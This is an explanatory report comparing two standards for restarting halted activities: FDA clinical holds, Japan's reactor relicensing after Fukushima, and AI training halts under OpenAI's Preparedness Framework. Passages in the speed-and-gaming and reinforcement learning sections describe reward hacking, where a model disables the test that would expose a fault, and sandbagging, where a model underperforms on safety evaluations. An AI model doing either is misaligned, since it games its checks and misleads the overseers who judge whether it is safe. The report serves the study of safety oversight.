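# Cause-specific remedy and full relicensing as standards for restarting halted activity

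## The two standards for ending a halt

Drug trials, nuclear reactors and, more recently, the training of advanced AI systems have all stopped for safety reasons and later started again. A *halt* is a stop that a regulator orders or an operator chooses, and that everyone involved expects may end with the activity resuming. Its *trigger* is the event or finding that led to it, such as a patient's unexpected illness, a leaking pipe or a worrying test result. Someone then has to decide what evidence is enough to restart the activity.

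Regulators use two standards for ending a halt. Under a *cause-specific remedy*, the operator has to correct only the deficiency that caused the halt. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) follows this standard when it lifts a clinical hold, which FDA's *IND Clinical Holds* (2018) describes as an order to delay or suspend a trial of an experimental drug. Under *full relicensing*, the operator has to show that the whole activity meets a complete current standard, whatever caused the halt. Japan has required this of its reactors since July 2013, when it applied new safety rules to plants that already held licences (Nuclear Regulation Authority, *Enforcement of the New Regulatory Requirements for Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors*, 2013).

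A hypothetical case shows how much the two standards differ. Suppose staff at a nuclear plant discover that an emergency cooling valve has been in the wrong position for a month, and they shut down the reactor. Under a cause-specific remedy, the operator resets the valve, finds out why it was wrong (perhaps a technician hung a tag on the wrong handle), corrects whatever led to that mistake, and restarts. Under full relicensing, the operator must also demonstrate the plant's defences against earthquakes, fires and floods, even though none of these had anything to do with the valve.

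### The earlier approval

Before the plant in the example stopped, reviewers had examined its design and operating rules and licensed it. Under a cause-specific remedy, they presume that this approval still holds for everything except the part that failed, so the restart test can cover only that known flaw. Under full relicensing, they drop that presumption. The operator may still submit old drawings and test records as evidence, but must prove each point again even if reviewers accepted that evidence before.

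A sensible reason for the presumption is that most of what the original reviewers examined has not changed since the trigger. If a pump fails because of a bad casting, an inspector learns about the casting and perhaps the foundry, but almost nothing about the control room. Reviewing the control room again would use time and scarce expertise, even though the failure gave little reason to doubt the original review of it.

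Some failures do raise doubts about the whole activity. If a fault passed every check meant to catch it, then either the checks were too weak or nobody carried them out properly, and both explanations apply equally to parts of the activity that have not failed yet. The presumption that the rest of the activity is sound therefore holds after an isolated fault, but not after one that shows the old standard or its enforcement was inadequate.

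The accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011 exposed weaknesses in the safety rules themselves. According to the Nuclear Regulation Authority, the rules before the accident left measures against severe accidents to the operators' discretion. The law also gave regulators no means to *backfit*, or apply new safety requirements to facilities licensed under older ones. A reactor elsewhere in Japan could therefore comply fully with the rules and still have the same weaknesses.

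It is not always obvious which kind of fault has occurred, and the ordinary method of finding out has a blind spot. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects plant operators to trace serious problems to a root cause. In the NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 2 (Regulatory Response) Inputs* (2026), a procedure for its inspectors, a root cause has to satisfy four conditions:

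- without it, the problem would not have occurred;
- once the operator corrects it, the problem will not recur;
- correcting it also prevents similar problems;
- the operator can realistically correct it.

Inspectors check that the operator kept asking "why?" until the remaining causes lay outside its control. A root cause can therefore be a failure to plan for lightning, but not the lightning strike itself.

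But a weak regulation also lies outside the operator's control. Honest, competent investigators who take this approach could find a true root cause without ever asking whether the rules were any good. Someone else has to assess the rules, and in Japan the criticisms of the old ones came largely from a commission of the national parliament.

### Extent-of-condition review

Many faults are broader than a bad casting but narrower than a bad rulebook. The NRC gives the example of several faulty procedures, which may point to a flaw in how the plant writes, reviews and approves procedures in general. Fixing only those procedures would be too little, but reopening the plant's earthquake analysis would seem excessive.

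An *extent-of-condition review* is the middle option. It is a search elsewhere in the plant or organisation for the same fault, or for faults with the same root cause. The NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Program* (2022) gives these two searches separate names. "Extent of condition" is the degree to which the actual condition exists in other equipment, programmes, processes or human performance. "Extent of cause" is the potential for the root cause to exist in those other places, where it may have produced quite different weaknesses. Here, "extent-of-condition review" covers both searches.

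In the invented case, the first search would have staff check the plant's other valves, and the second would have them check other work that depends on the same tags. The NRC gives a similar example. After a misalignment in a safety injection system, which supplies emergency cooling water to a reactor, a plant's fire protection staff noticed that their fire suppression systems used the same method of tagging and alignment. They reported this to the committee reviewing the incident so that the plant would change the fire suppression procedure and train the fire protection staff. Correcting only the original misalignment would have left the shared method in place.

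In an extent-of-condition review, the trigger still guides where inspectors look. An inspector who follows the tags would examine the fire system but not the height of the sea wall, because no shared condition or cause connects the two. The review therefore covers more than a cause-specific remedy but less than full relicensing.

How much further is a matter of degree. The NRC runs three levels of extra inspection, depending on how serious a plant's problems are. At the lowest, inspectors mainly probe the operator's own analysis. At the middle level they also judge for themselves how far the problem extends. At the highest they look into programmes that routine inspections do not cover, and they sample every key attribute of the affected safety areas, including those with no known problem. That begins to resemble a review of the whole plant, though inspectors still measure the plant against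 obligations it already has. (These inspections respond to declining performance and do not presuppose a shutdown, so they are not restart rules as such. Their definitions carry over well enough.)

Nobody can fix the scope of the middle option on the first day. According to guidance from the Energy Facility Contractors Group (EFCOG), whose members work at US Department of Energy sites, some problems are obvious candidates for such a review from the outset. For others, the need appears only during the causal analysis, or occasionally after corrective work has begun. EFCOG therefore warns reviewers against a "checklist mentality". An operator facing this test may have to begin work without knowing how much it will eventually have to show.

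### Capability triggers and reinforcement learning runs

In the examples so far, something broke or somebody made a mistake. AI developers have added a trigger that can apply even when nothing has gone wrong. A *capability trigger* is a finding that an AI model can, or may be able to, do something defined in advance as dangerous.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for handling severe risks, contains several such thresholds. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find previously unknown security flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The policy then calls for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical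 cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level of capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. By September 1, it had concluded that Astra met the threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

Standards developed for faults such as broken valves are hard to apply to this trigger for two reasons. First, the trigger can rest on uncertainty. In early August OpenAI had only a possibility it could not rule out, so further tests might in principle have removed the reason for concern without anyone fixing anything. Second, there may be no defect to correct. A model that is very good at finding security flaws may be working as its makers hoped, and defenders want the same skill. If a cause-specific remedy has to correct "the cause", the most likely candidate is the gap between what the model can do and the safeguards around it. But that is an interpretation, and what the remedy must correct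 depends heavily on how broadly one defines the gap.

A halt may stop training itself, well before any release. In a *reinforcement learning (RL) run*, a model learns by trial and error to earn reward. It repeatedly attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program. A grader, often another piece of software, scores each attempt, and the training process adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers can generally stop a run and resume it later from a saved copy of the model, so a halt need not destroy earlier work.

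An RL run can be dangerous while it is in progress, because the model may run code and use other tools during its attempts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in RL training on the company's latest models intended for deployment. It explains that frontier runs can combine advanced capabilities with access to sensitive systems and networks. It also describes reward hacking, in which a model gets high rewards without achieving the intended result. For instance, a model meant to repair a program might learn to disable the test that exposes the fault.

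### What must be shown, who decides, and who must prove it

People who disagree about a restart are often disagreeing about different questions: what must be shown, who decides whether it has been shown, and who bears the burden of proof, meaning who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. One person thinks the test is too narrow. Another accepts the test but does not trust the official or executive who applies it. A third objects that the operator gets the benefit of the doubt.

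Under the FDA's restart rule, the trial's sponsor must correct the deficiencies that the agency cited or otherwise satisfy the agency that the trial can proceed, according to the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations. An FDA official, usually a division director, decides whether to lift the hold. The sponsor may not resume until the FDA gives notice that it has done so, even if the agency misses its own deadline for replying. By contrast, the FDA says that an application for a new trial takes effect 30 days after the agency receives it unless the agency imposes a hold. A clinical hold therefore shifts the burden onto the sponsor, but what the sponsor must show remains narrow.

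Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. A company with this arrangement could adopt a very demanding restart standard and still judge its own compliance.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run, with full safety cases as the eventual aim. This puts the burden on the developer but leaves open how much the argument must cover. A safety case could address one repaired flaw or an entire training programme.

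Cause-specific remedy and full relicensing are two standards for what must be shown before halted activity can restart. The discussion here focuses on that requirement, and covers who decides and the burden of proof only where they change how a standard works in practice.

### Speed, thoroughness and gaming

*Speed* is the time from the start of the halt to permission to restart. It includes diagnosis and repair as well as official review, because even a narrow test can take a long time to meet if nobody can find the cause. Speed is an imperfect measure of a standard because a lawsuit or a shortage of reviewers can prolong a halt under either one. A difference in length between two halts may therefore have little to do with what the operators had to show.

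*Thoroughness* is how much of the activity's serious risk the restart test examines, including risk unrelated to the trigger. It depends on depth as well as breadth, since reviewers who skim the paperwork for every system in a plant may learn less than a team that takes one pump apart.

*Gaming* a restart test means meeting its literal terms without reducing the risk it is meant to address. An operator can do this in good faith. The NRC's list of common problems in root cause analysis begins with defining the scope too narrowly, which can be an honest mistake. A narrowly defined problem is also easier to declare solved. A complete standard can be gamed in different ways, because it has many more requirements that an operator might meet only on paper.

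Regulators have ruled out some of the simpler ways to end a halt. When a poor score on a performance indicator has put a US reactor under closer oversight, the NRC requires the plant to pass an inspection of causes and corrections as well as return the score to normal. Similarly, when a sponsor sends the FDA a *complete response*, a reply that addresses every deficiency in the hold letter, the FDA still judges whether the reply resolves those deficiencies. If addressing them were enough, a well-organised reply could restart a trial that was no safer than before.

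An AI model may also distort the results of its own test. OpenAI defines "sandbagging" as a model's ability and propensity to respond to safety or capability evaluations in a way that differs significantly from its performance under real conditions. A model that sandbags could pass a restart test even if its developer prepared the test in good faith. OpenAI says it would look for testing methods that overcome the problem or, failing that, assume a conservative upper bound on the model's capabilities.

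## FDA clinical holds: correcting the cited deficiency

Before testing an experimental drug on people in the United States, a sponsor must file an investigational new drug application (IND) with the FDA. US law ordinarily forbids anyone to ship a drug across state lines until the agency has approved it for sale. FDA's *Administrative Processing of Clinical Holds for Investigational New Drug Applications* (2026), a procedure for staff at the centre that regulates vaccines, gene therapies and other biological products, describes an IND as a request for an exemption from that law. The exemption covers only testing, so when the FDA lifts a clinical hold, the trial can go ahead, but the sponsor still needs marketing approval before it can sell the drug.

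### Grounds for a hold

Drug trials usually go through three phases. Phase 1 looks mainly at safety and dose in a small group, while Phases 2 and 3 look for benefit in larger ones. The rules for holds are in 21 CFR 312.42, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010). The FDA may hold a Phase 1 trial if it finds any of the following:

- participants face an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury;
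- the investigators running the trial lack the training and experience for it;
- the investigator brochure, which summarises what is known about the drug, is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete;
- the IND does not contain enough information to assess the risks;
- the drug is for a life-threatening disease, and the trial shuts out men or women who have the disease because the drug might harm their fertility or their future children.

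All of these grounds apply to Phase 2 and 3 trials too. The FDA may also hold a later trial whose design is clearly too poor to meet its stated objectives.

Most of these grounds can apply before anyone is harmed. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* gives examples of deficiencies, including animal data that do not support the planned dose and a plan to dose every participant at once with a product that could cause an unpredictable acute reaction. In these cases the deficiency itself triggers the hold, and the sponsor corrects it by supplying data or rewriting the plan. When an injury or death triggers the hold, somebody has to work out what deficiency led to the harm.

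### The order and the hold letter

The FDA must try to resolve the matter with the sponsor before it orders a hold, unless participants face an immediate and serious risk. Most potential holds are resolved at this stage, particularly those over inadequate patient monitoring, according to FDA's *Submitting and Reviewing Complete Responses to Clinical Holds* (2000). Counts of holds therefore leave out many problems that sponsors fixed after a phone call. The FDA's biologics centre may skip the discussion if the sponsor has already stopped the trial for safety reasons and is investigating.

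The FDA can order a clinical hold by telephone. After that, the sponsor of an ongoing trial may not give the drug to new participants, and those already taking it should stop unless the FDA allows them to continue. It may do so if the potential benefits outweigh the risks of further treatment, according to *Responding to a Clinical Hold* (2024), a guide from the US National Institutes of Health. The FDA can also impose a partial hold, which stops only some of the trials under an IND or part of a single trial.

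Within 30 days of the order, the director of the responsible FDA division must send the sponsor a written explanation. Under the procedures of both the drug centre and the biologics centre, this hold letter gives the specific reasons for the hold and the steps the sponsor should take to address them. Reviewers may add other comments but must label these "nonhold" issues, which the sponsor does not have to settle to end the hold.

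### The response and the 30-day deadline

The sponsor then prepares a complete response. The FDA's drug centre considers a response complete if it addresses every listed deficiency, while the biologics centre requires enough information to decide whether to lift the hold. A response that addresses every item but lacks important data might therefore count as complete only at the drug centre.

If the response is incomplete, the hold stays in place and the deadline for the FDA's decision does not start. The drug centre's staff have 14 days to tell the sponsor that the response is incomplete, and the biologics centre's staff have 30. The agency also tells the sponsor what is missing. A partial response does not start the deadline even if the sponsor sends it deliberately and plans to send more data later.

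The FDA wants a complete response to contain only answers to the hold issues. Sponsors are to send anything else separately and type "CLINICAL HOLD COMPLETE RESPONSE" in large, bold letters at the top of the cover letter. If a sponsor adds information during the review, the agency can read it in the time left or start a new 30-day period.

The FDA must reply in writing within 30 calendar days of receiving a complete response. It can lift the hold, reduce it to a partial hold or continue it, and must give reasons unless it lifts the hold completely. Congress created this deadline in 1997. The agency first aimed to meet it for 75% of complete responses, then for 90% from fiscal year 1999. FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 still includes a goal for responding to clinical holds. If reviewers run late, they telephone the sponsor to discuss progress, and the trial stays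 on hold in the meantime.

A sponsor that disagrees with the reasons for a hold can ask the FDA to reconsider. Regenxbio, a gene therapy company, sued the agency in November 2019, claiming that it had imposed a hold without warning or a reasoned explanation. The FDA removed the hold two months later, according to *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023), an article in the drug regulation trade publication Pink Sheet. If every trial under an IND has been on hold for a year, the FDA may declare the IND inactive.

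### How narrow the restart clause is

Under 21 CFR 312.42(e), a trial can resume when the sponsor "corrects the deficiency(ies) previously cited or otherwise satisfies the agency" that it can proceed. On its wording alone, this test is narrow. "Previously cited" ties it to what the agency has already told the sponsor. "Or" makes satisfying the agency in some other way an alternative to correction, so a sponsor that has corrected every cited deficiency should not have to do both.

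Satisfying the agency, the alternative to correcting the deficiency, gives both the sponsor and the FDA some flexibility. A sponsor might produce new data showing that the FDA's concern was unfounded, or offer a safeguard against a problem that cannot be fully corrected. But the regulation does not define what "satisfies" the agency. The FDA's drug centre paraphrases the clause as satisfying the agency that the trial "is safe to proceed", which could lead the FDA to review more than the deficiencies it originally cited.

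FDA procedure widens the test further by allowing both centres to continue a hold if reviewers find new deficiencies in the complete response. If a sponsor answers a concern about toxicity by switching to smaller but more frequent doses, and has no animal data on the new schedule, the FDA could keep the trial on hold for lack of those data, even though it did not request them in the hold letter. That seems sensible, because a correction can introduce a fault of its own, but it means the letter may not list everything the sponsor will have to show.

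The FDA's drug centre tells its reviewers that they should generally not raise the kind of deficiencies they would look for in a marketing application. Marc Scheineson, a lawyer and former FDA associate commissioner, thinks reviewers are less restrained in practice. He told Pink Sheet that answering the agency's questions can require the equivalent of a "mini new drug application", and that after three to five rounds some trials never come off hold. But his complaint is mostly about new INDs, and he gave no figures.

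Restarting a held trial differs from starting one under a new IND because the FDA has already allowed the rest of the trial to go ahead. When it holds a trial that has never begun, it has not yet accepted the rest of the application and has no earlier decision to rely on. After lifting a hold, the agency can still impose another on any of the usual grounds. The restart test is narrow partly because the FDA does not have to find every problem before it lifts the hold.

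### How often the FDA imposes holds, and how long they last

Most new trials are never put on hold. In fiscal year 2013 the FDA's drug centre received 1,410 new INDs and put 125 of them, or 8.9%, on hold during the first 30 days. Chemistry and manufacturing problems were the most common reason, followed by clinical and then toxicology concerns. More than half of the held INDs became active within a year. The hold rate for cancer drugs is similar. An FDA analysis of 956 products in applications from 2014 to 2017 found holds on 75 (about 8%), two-thirds of them before a Phase 1 trial had begun, according to an article on the blog Awesome Capital (2024).

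Counts that include ongoing trials are higher. *Pink Sheet* reported that the drug centre imposed 380 holds in fiscal year 2022 (259 full and 121 partial), up from 234 in 2018 and the most in 12 years. At the biologics centre, holds on cell and gene therapies fell from 147 in 2018 to 70 in 2022, when the centre imposed 115 holds in all. These figures are counts, not rates, so growth in the number of trials could explain part of a rise. The totals are also uncertain, because the *Wall Street Journal*, using data from a freedom-of-information request, counted 747 holds in 2022, about 250 more than *Pink Sheet*'s figures for the two centres combined. Mixing fiscal and calendar years seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

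Outsiders can study only a small and probably unrepresentative share of holds in detail. CGTLive (2024), a news site on cell and gene therapy, described a list of 94 holds from January 2020 to January 2024 compiled by two researchers, Venkatesh and Pacifici, who attributed 48 to clinical data, 27 to manufacturing and 19 to preclinical data. But the FDA imposed about five times that number in 2022 alone, so the list probably consists mainly of holds that companies chose to announce. Companies have more reason to tell investors about a death in a trial than about an impurity in a drug that nobody has taken yet, which may explain why clinical problems were the most common cause on the list, whereas manufacturing problems were the most common among the new INDs of 2013.

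The best figures on duration cover only the 33 holds on cell and gene therapies that companies publicly announced between January 2020 and December 2022. These holds most commonly followed an adverse event or a death. The FDA had lifted about 80% of them by the end of the study, after an average of 6.2 months. That average excludes the holds still in force, so the average for all 33 must be longer. The FDA most often asked companies to amend the trial's protocol.

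The FDA's review may account for little of that time. If the agency received one complete response and used its full 30 days, about five of the 6.2 months fell outside the review. In those months, the sponsor may have been waiting for the hold letter, looking for the cause, running experiments or rewriting the protocol. It may also have sent a response that the FDA rejected as incomplete. A published average doesn't show how long each of these steps took. Members of Congress sought part of that breakdown in March 2023, when they asked the FDA how long it took to lift holds on cell and gene therapies after receiving a response (U.S. House of Representatives, 2023).

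The FDA has put much of its recent effort into preventing holds. A pilot programme in 2023 and 2024 reduced the number of holds on gene therapies, according to Inside Health Policy's account of *CBER/OTP clinical hold pilot assessment for cellular and gene therapy INDs* (Tull, Boehmer and colleagues). In June 2026 the agency proposed another pilot, in which sponsors would work with research institutions to submit better Phase 1 applications in stages (FDA, *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development*, 2026).

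### The hold on RP-A501, from trigger to lift

In 2025 a patient died in a trial of RP-A501, a gene therapy from Rocket Pharmaceuticals for Danon disease, a rare inherited disorder that leads to heart failure. Male patients often die in adolescence or early adulthood, and the only available treatment is a heart transplant. Patients receive RP-A501 as a single infusion of a modified virus that carries a working copy of the affected gene into heart cells. The Phase 2 trial was to treat 12 patients, with no control group.

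Some earlier patients had shown activation of complement, a part of the immune system that helps attack microbes. To reduce this, Rocket had recently added an immune-suppressing drug to patients' pre-infusion treatment, according to CGTLive's *FDA Lifts Clinical Hold on Rocket's Trial for Danon Disease Gene Therapy* (2025). The patient who died had developed capillary leak syndrome, in which fluid escapes from small blood vessels, and an acute systemic infection. Clinical Trials Arena reported that a second patient had similar symptoms and recovered.

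Rocket stopped dosing when it learned of the event, and the FDA imposed a hold on May 23, 2025. The company's root cause analysis focused on the added drug, which blocks a complement protein called C3. On August 20, 89 days after the hold began, Rocket announced that the FDA had lifted it and confirmed that the company had satisfactorily addressed the issues.

The new protocol dropped the preventive C3 inhibitor but kept the other immune-suppressing drugs. It also lowered the threshold for giving eculizumab, which blocks a different complement protein, to patients who showed signs of impending complement activation. Rocket cut the gene therapy dose by about 43%, from 6.7 × 10¹³ to 3.8 × 10¹³ genome copies per kilogram. The FDA allowed the company to treat three patients at this dose, at least four weeks apart.

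Besides removing the suspected drug, these changes brought the trial closer to Rocket's Phase 1 study, in which the patients were alive and stable more than four years after treatment. Going back to a regimen with a good record is a reasonable precaution when the cause is uncertain, because it might help even if the C3 inhibitor was not the cause. But if the next patients do well, doctors will not know how much of the improvement came from the lower dose and how much from dropping the inhibitor.

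This still looks like a cause-specific remedy. Rocket's announcement covers dose, immune suppression and the spacing of patients, with no indication that the FDA reopened the manufacturing process or the animal studies. The halt was also short, about half the average length of announced holds on cell and gene therapies. Finishing the trial is taking much longer. In its third-quarter 2026 results, Rocket said its priority was to complete dosing by mid-2027.

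### Where the test can fail

A sponsor has to correct the deficiency that the FDA cited, but the agency may have cited it on thin evidence, so the sponsor can correct the wrong thing. 21 CFR 312.42 does not require the sponsor to trace the problem to a root cause, whereas the NRC expects a nuclear operator to do so for a serious problem. In a trial of 12 people, one death and one similar illness can suggest a cause without ruling out others, especially when the patients were already very sick. The FDA can partly compensate by asking for several precautions at once and having the trial restart slowly, as it did with RP-A501.

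Even a correct diagnosis may not prevent later harm. The FDA had already imposed and lifted one hold on RP-A501 in 2021, over patient selection and safety management (FDAnews' *FDA Lifts Hold on Rocket Pharma's Danon Disease Therapy*). A patient died four years later, after Rocket had added a new drug to the regimen.

Outsiders can rarely check whether a correction matched the deficiency, because what the public knows about a hold generally comes from the sponsor. According to FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026), an internal analysis in 2015 found that companies left out 85% of the agency's safety and efficacy concerns when announcing that it had not approved a product. Those were marketing decisions rather than holds, but a company announcing a hold has much the same incentives to be selective. The FDA has published some of its marketing rejections, called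 "complete response letters", but it appeared to have paused these disclosures by November 2026 (Liu, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, 2026).

Sometimes even the sponsor does not know exactly what is wrong. A supplier can give the FDA a "master file" of confidential information, about an ingredient for example, which a sponsor cites in its IND. If the file is deficient, the FDA's biologics centre explains the details to the supplier and may tell the sponsor only the general subject. The sponsor's response then includes a letter from the supplier saying it has dealt with the problem.

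Secrecy also makes it harder for other companies to look for the same fault in their own trials. The agency can do this more easily because it sees all the applications. When the biologics centre considers a hold on an active IND, its reviewers take into account any relevant knowledge of similar products. That could work somewhat like an extent-of-condition review, but the restart clause does not require one.

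The FDA also depends on the sponsor for most of its evidence, although its reviewers can reject an argument or ask for more data. Rocket ran its own root cause analysis, had a commercial interest in the result and proposed to continue with the same product. The main deterrent to lying is that the FDA can terminate an IND that contains an untrue statement of a material fact or omits material information that the rules require. That power does little to address an honest analysis that stopped too early.

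### Why a narrow test may be enough for a drug trial

A restart test does not have to catch every danger if other protections limit the harm from a mistake. Drug trials have several such protections. They expose few people, particularly in early phases, and the FDA can reduce the number further for a restart. If the diagnosis in the RP-A501 case was wrong, the mistake might well have shown up in one patient before the next received the therapy.

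Participants have also normally agreed to take the risk. The FDA is stricter in the rare cases where they have not. A trial that relies on the exception from informed consent for emergency research needs the agency's written authorisation before it can start, while an ordinary trial can start by default after 30 days. However, the value of consent depends on the information participants are given. A patient with Danon disease might reasonably accept a high risk, since the alternative is often a transplant or an early death, but would want to know why the FDA had stopped the trial.

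Monitoring continues after the restart. Sponsors must promptly investigate serious and unexpected adverse experiences and report them to the FDA. If they fail to do so, the agency can terminate the IND. It can also impose a new hold by telephone. A narrow test for lifting a hold would be much harder to defend if the FDA had to wait for an annual inspection to learn that a correction had failed.

The strongest protection is the full review before the drug can be sold, when the FDA examines all the evidence on its safety, efficacy and quality. Reviewers who lift a hold can therefore leave questions about large-scale manufacturing or long-term benefit for that stage, when there will be more data to answer them. Many applications do not pass this review at the first attempt. Among those filed in fiscal year 2024, the FDA approved 76% of priority applications and 68% of standard ones in the first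 review cycle, according to preliminary figures.

This review is less reassuring for rare diseases, where there may never be many patients to study. Rocket hopes its 12-patient trial will support accelerated approval, an earlier form of marketing approval, based on protein levels and the mass of the heart's left ventricle. Longer follow-up could then support full approval. Reviewers will look at the whole product, but some side effects are too uncommon to appear in such a small group.

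A later review protects the much larger number of patients who might take the drug once it is on sale, but it cannot help anyone the restarted trial has already harmed. The argument for a narrow restart test therefore depends on a mistaken restart harming only a small number of people who agreed to the risk. It would be much weaker for an activity that could seriously harm outsiders before any full review.

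## Japan's reactors since 2013: meeting the whole new standard

A reactor accident can harm people who never agreed to the risk, including many who live far from the plant. Katsuta (2017), in *Japan's New Regulatory Standards for Nuclear Power and Reprocessing Plants*, reports that contamination from Fukushima Daiichi reached a little over 250 km. Before the accident, local disaster plans covered only places within 8 to 10 km of a plant. Regulators cannot rely on small meltdowns to test a reactor's defences, and after the accident Japan chose full relicensing.

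### Why the old licences no longer counted

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut Fukushima Daiichi off from the grid, and the tsunami flooded its emergency generators, batteries and switchboards. Three reactors lost their cooling and melted down, and hydrogen leaked out and exploded. Engineers call this a common cause failure because one event disabled several safety systems meant to back each other up. The old rules required operators to show that a single failure would not damage the reactor core, but they did not require them to show that the plant could survive losing all those systems at once.

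The accident discredited the regulator as well. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. A parliamentary commission found that regulators had made little effort to adopt foreign technology or improve how they dealt with uncertain risks. A separate government inquiry found that nobody had comprehensively assessed the hazards that might trigger an accident, such as fires, volcanic eruptions and landslides.

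Parliament changed the law in June 2012 to allow backfitting and to remove the planned use of nuclear energy from the criteria for a permit. The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced the old agency that September, and its new requirements took effect on July 8, 2013. The NRA admitted that it had written them under strict time constraints and expected to keep revising them.

By then nearly all of Japan's reactors had stopped, though no single order had stopped them all. Some shut down during the earthquake, and Hamaoka, on the coast west of Tokyo, closed at the government's request. Others stopped for routine maintenance and did not start again. The last to stop was Tomari 3, on the northern island of Hokkaido, in May 2012. Ohi 3 and 4 ran again for about a year under an interim test. Most of these reactors had suffered no accident, but each now had to pass the new review.

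### What the standard covers

The operator has to calculate a "design basis ground motion", the strongest earthquake shaking that the plant's safety equipment must withstand. The NRA requires a three-dimensional survey of the ground beneath the site because layers of rock and soil can amplify seismic waves.

The operator also has to examine nearby faults, and may not put the most important safety structures where a "capable" fault, one that might move in future, reaches the surface. A fault counts as capable if the operator cannot rule out movement in roughly the last 120,000 to 130,000 years. If the geological layers from that period are missing or unclear, the operator has to look back as far as 400,000 years. Because doubt about a fault counts against the operator, the burden of proof is on the side that wants to restart.

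The plant must also withstand a tsunami larger than any on record, with defences such as seawalls and watertight doors. Operators have to consider tornadoes, forest fires and any volcano within 160 km. The NRA also tightened existing requirements, including those on electricity. A plant now needs 24 hours of battery power, up from 30 minutes. It also needs a third permanently installed generator, two mobile ones and enough fuel for seven days.

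The requirements for severe accidents were mostly new. An operator must assume that several safety systems fail together, then show that its staff could still lower the reactor's pressure, pump in water with mobile equipment and keep the containment intact. The operator must also have ways to limit the spread of radioactive material if those measures fail.

The terrorism rules deal mainly with a deliberate aircraft crash. Operators must store mobile equipment in several places so that one impact cannot destroy all of it. They must also build a "specialized safety facility", a backup site with its own control room, pumps and power supply. In the NRA's example, the facility is 100 m from the reactor building.

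The NRA gave operators extra time for this facility. It also gave operators of pressurised water reactors, a different type from those at Fukushima, five years to install filtered vents. These vents release gas from the containment while trapping much of the radioactive material. The NRA reasoned that these reactors' larger containments would take longer to fail. Katsuta objects that several European countries had fitted such filters regardless of reactor type. All ten reactors whose owners applied on the first day were pressurised water reactors.

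Operators choose how to meet many of the requirements, so reviewers often have to judge an argument rather than check that equipment is installed. One difficult case was the volcanic risk at Sendai, Kyushu Electric Power's plant in south-west Japan. The Aira caldera, 53 km away, last had a catastrophic eruption about 30,000 years ago, and deposits from fast-moving flows of hot gas and ash lie within 5 km of the plant. Kyushu Electric argued that it could predict such an eruption, and the NRA accepted this, although many volcanologists said prediction was scientifically impossible. The complete standard required the company to address the risk, but did not ensure that its answer was sound.

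The standard also leaves out evacuation plans, which local governments handle outside the NRA's restart review. The governor of Kagoshima, the prefecture that hosts the Sendai plant, decided that evacuation planning for hospitals and care homes had to cover only those within 10 km of the plant, rather than 30 km. That reduced the number of facilities in the plan from 244 to 17.

### From application to restart

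An operator needs the NRA's approval for three things:

- a change to its reactor installation permit, which covers the basic design and whether the site is suitable;
- a construction plan, which covers the detailed design of the equipment;
- an operational safety programme, which covers how staff will run the plant.

The NRA can review all three at the same time, but it has to settle the basic design before it can finish checking the details. Once reviewers have drafted a report on the installation permit, the NRA normally consults the public for a month and then makes its formal decision. The plant can return to commercial operation only after inspectors have checked it both before and after the reactor starts up.

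Sendai 1 went through these steps first. Kyushu Electric applied on July 8, 2013. In March 2014 the NRA moved Sendai to the front of the queue, partly because the company had raised its design basis ground motion from 540 to 620 gal, a unit of acceleration (gravity is about 980 gal). Most other companies were reluctant to raise their figures because assuming stronger shaking can require expensive rebuilding. The NRA granted the permit on September 10, 2014, and approved the construction plan in March 2015. The reactor started in August 2015 and returned to commercial operation on September 10.

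Some seismologists still thought 620 gal was too low. Even so, a company had improved its safety case on a point unrelated to anything that had gone wrong at its own plant. A cause-specific remedy would not have required that improvement.

### Backfitting after a restart

A reactor that has passed the review can later fall short of the standard, because the NRA keeps adding to it. Yamanaka (2019), in *Application of back-fitting rules*, lists nine additions between 2014 and early 2019. One followed an incident at the Byron plant in the United States, where the equipment could not detect that one phase of the outside power supply had failed. Others came from the restart reviews. After examining Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 and 7, the NRA required further measures against overpressure in reactor containments. A public comment on Mihama 3 led the NRA to re-examine volcanic ash, which can clog the air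 filters of emergency generators.

In these cases the NRA did something close to an industry-wide extent-of-condition review. A slow applicant risks having requirements added to the standard while its review is under way.

The NRA normally sets a deadline for meeting each requirement it adds. Yamanaka, then an NRA commissioner, explained that the agency considers the risk of waiting first and the time operators need second. The NRA wants a grace period partly so that it can adopt a new requirement without automatically stopping every reactor in the country. A regulator might hesitate to raise the standard at all if doing so always meant an immediate shutdown.

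Deadlines are supposed to stay fixed whatever an operator's circumstances. The NRA moved the deadline for the specialized safety facility from July 2018 to five years after it approved a reactor's main construction plan, because it could not review the backup facility before settling the plant's design. It refused to move the deadline again, and in April 2019 it decided that reactors without the facility would have to stop operating at their deadlines.

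Sendai 1, the first reactor to restart under the new rules, had the earliest deadline, March 17, 2020. Kyushu Electric shut it down the day before because the company was still building the facility, although nothing had broken. It was the first reactor to be shut down under the rules. The facility became available on November 11.

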